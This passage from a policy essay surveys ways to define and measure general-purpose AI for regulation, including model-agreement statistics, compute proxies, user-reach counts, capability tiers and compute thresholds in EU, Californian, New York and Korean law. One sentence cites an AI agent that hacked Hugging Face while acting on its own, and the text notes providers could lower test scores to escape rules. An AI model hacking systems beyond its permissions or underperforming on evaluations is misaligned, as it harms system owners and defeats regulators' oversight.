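κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. Suppose the original and modified models each get 70 percent of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right 49 percent of the time and give the same wrong answer 3 percent of the time, so expected agreement is 52 percent. If they actually agree on 76 percent of answers, κ is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. A κ of 1 would mean the models always give the same answer.

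The two methods can give different results. A modified model may give different answers but be just as able overall, so κ falls while the profile stays the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the profile because the Act is about a wide range of tasks, and because the regulator could reuse results from the test of generality. However, a narrow but dangerous change might barely affect the profile. Further training in virology, for example, could leave the four broad abilities almost unchanged, so a regulator would also need specific tests for hazards.

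Testing every modified version would be expensive, so they also consider proxies, such as the compute, data or money spent on the modification. They warn that adding a skill is much harder than removing one, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects. They propose experiments to test how well each proxy predicts a change in the profile, for example by gradually reducing the numerical precision of a model's parameters and retesting it at each step. They don't suggest a cut-off, which they consider a policy choice. The Commission's rule, a third of the original training compute, is such a proxy, but it doesn't account for the type of change.

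A related dispute concerns models derived from one that has already passed its safety checks. The third draft of the EU's code of practice would have exempted such a model from repeating those checks if, among other conditions, it scored no higher than the original on any leading benchmark of general capability. The industry submission proposes requiring this in only a majority of benchmark categories, and lists six that might be relevant. A model could then stay level in four of them, become far better at software engineering and at planning and acting autonomously, and still meet this condition.

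### Counting users

Reach is a separate reason for regulating a model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It focuses mainly on bias. A slight political slant may hardly matter in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions of conversations, even if the model is far from the most capable.

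Röttger and colleagues propose that companies offering access to models report monthly how many people in the EU sent each model more than a set number of requests. The companies would count registered users, IP addresses for people without an account, and customers who connect their own software to the model. Such a customer may run an app with thousands of users, so it would have to report its users too. Röttger and colleagues reject download counts and surveys as substitutes, partly because most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

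They expect reporting to start at thousands of users and bring in hundreds of companies, while a model's reach would count towards systemic risk only at millions of users. Companies would keep reporting until they could show they had fallen below the threshold, so that their status wouldn't change every month. The Act already presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users, but this is only one of several criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model.

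User counts are easier to collect than test scores, and a provider can't reduce them by making its model answer badly. But they are only available after release, and they don't measure generality, since a transcription app could have millions of users for a single task. Röttger and colleagues assume that the regulator knows nothing about the content of conversations, so their data couldn't show how many kinds of task people use a model for.

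### Degrees of generality as tiers

Some proposals use several tiers instead of a single line between general and narrow. *Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, grades AI systems by how well they perform and whether they are narrow or general. An "emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system must reach its level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper rates ChatGPT as emerging and general, and the protein model AlphaFold as superhuman and narrow.

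The levels would give a regulator a scale of pass marks, but the researchers don't supply a task battery. A coverage curve could fill part of that gap. Suppose a system reaches the 50th percentile on 80 percent of tasks and the 90th percentile on 30 percent. With a coverage cut-off of 60 percent, it would be a competent general system but not an expert one. The scheme therefore ranks general systems by capability rather than breadth. The researchers treat autonomy separately, because the people who deploy a system partly decide how much it does on its own.

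Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, includes autonomy in the trigger. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes tiers of safety requirements that get stricter with each property that is strong, starting from no special requirements for a system that is weak in all three. Systems that are strong in all three and exceed a compute cap would be prohibited. He suggests a cap of 10^27 FLOP for training and a limit on how fast a system can run.

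Counting properties keeps the trigger from depending on generality alone. The agent that hacked Hugging Face was dangerous because it acted on its own and was good at hacking, and a broad chatbot that could only answer questions would not have posed the same threat. Aguirre's approach also includes narrow systems in the lower tiers if they are highly capable or autonomous. But it weights each property equally, so a broad but mediocre chatbot could be placed in the same tier as a narrow system that is brilliant at designing proteins.

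It also requires three measurements instead of one. If each rating has a 10 percent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one is wrong. A provider could also drop a tier by lowering whichever property was easiest to change. But tiers would still suit an imprecise measure better than a single cut-off if the steps between them were small, because a mistake would then change a provider's duties only slightly, whereas a mistake at a single cut-off could impose every duty or remove them all.

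### The law in late 2026

The EU now has the power to enforce its rules, but it still relies heavily on what providers report about themselves. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible for these evaluations had 36 staff in July. Mätzler thinks the AI Office's first requests for information suggest that it expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk.

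*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter in which three organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The EU would need this ability even more if it used a direct test of generality, since a regulator can't trust low scores it can't check.

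The 10^25 threshold has been under pressure for more than a year. France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and letting providers rebut it. Industry asked for 10^26 in its submission. The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, without reopening the law. Its priorities for 2026 included reviewing the threshold, but not working on the other criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

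Laws elsewhere mostly use a figure ten times higher. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving part of the training to a later stage. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, leaves the figure to a decree, which also sets it at 10^26.

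California's law also includes a condition about breadth, covering only "foundation models", which are trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. As in the EU, the law doesn't specify how to measure these properties. In practice the compute threshold excludes most specialised models, because few are trained with anywhere near 10^26 operations. If developers started to train specialised models on that scale, courts would have to decide what "generality" means.
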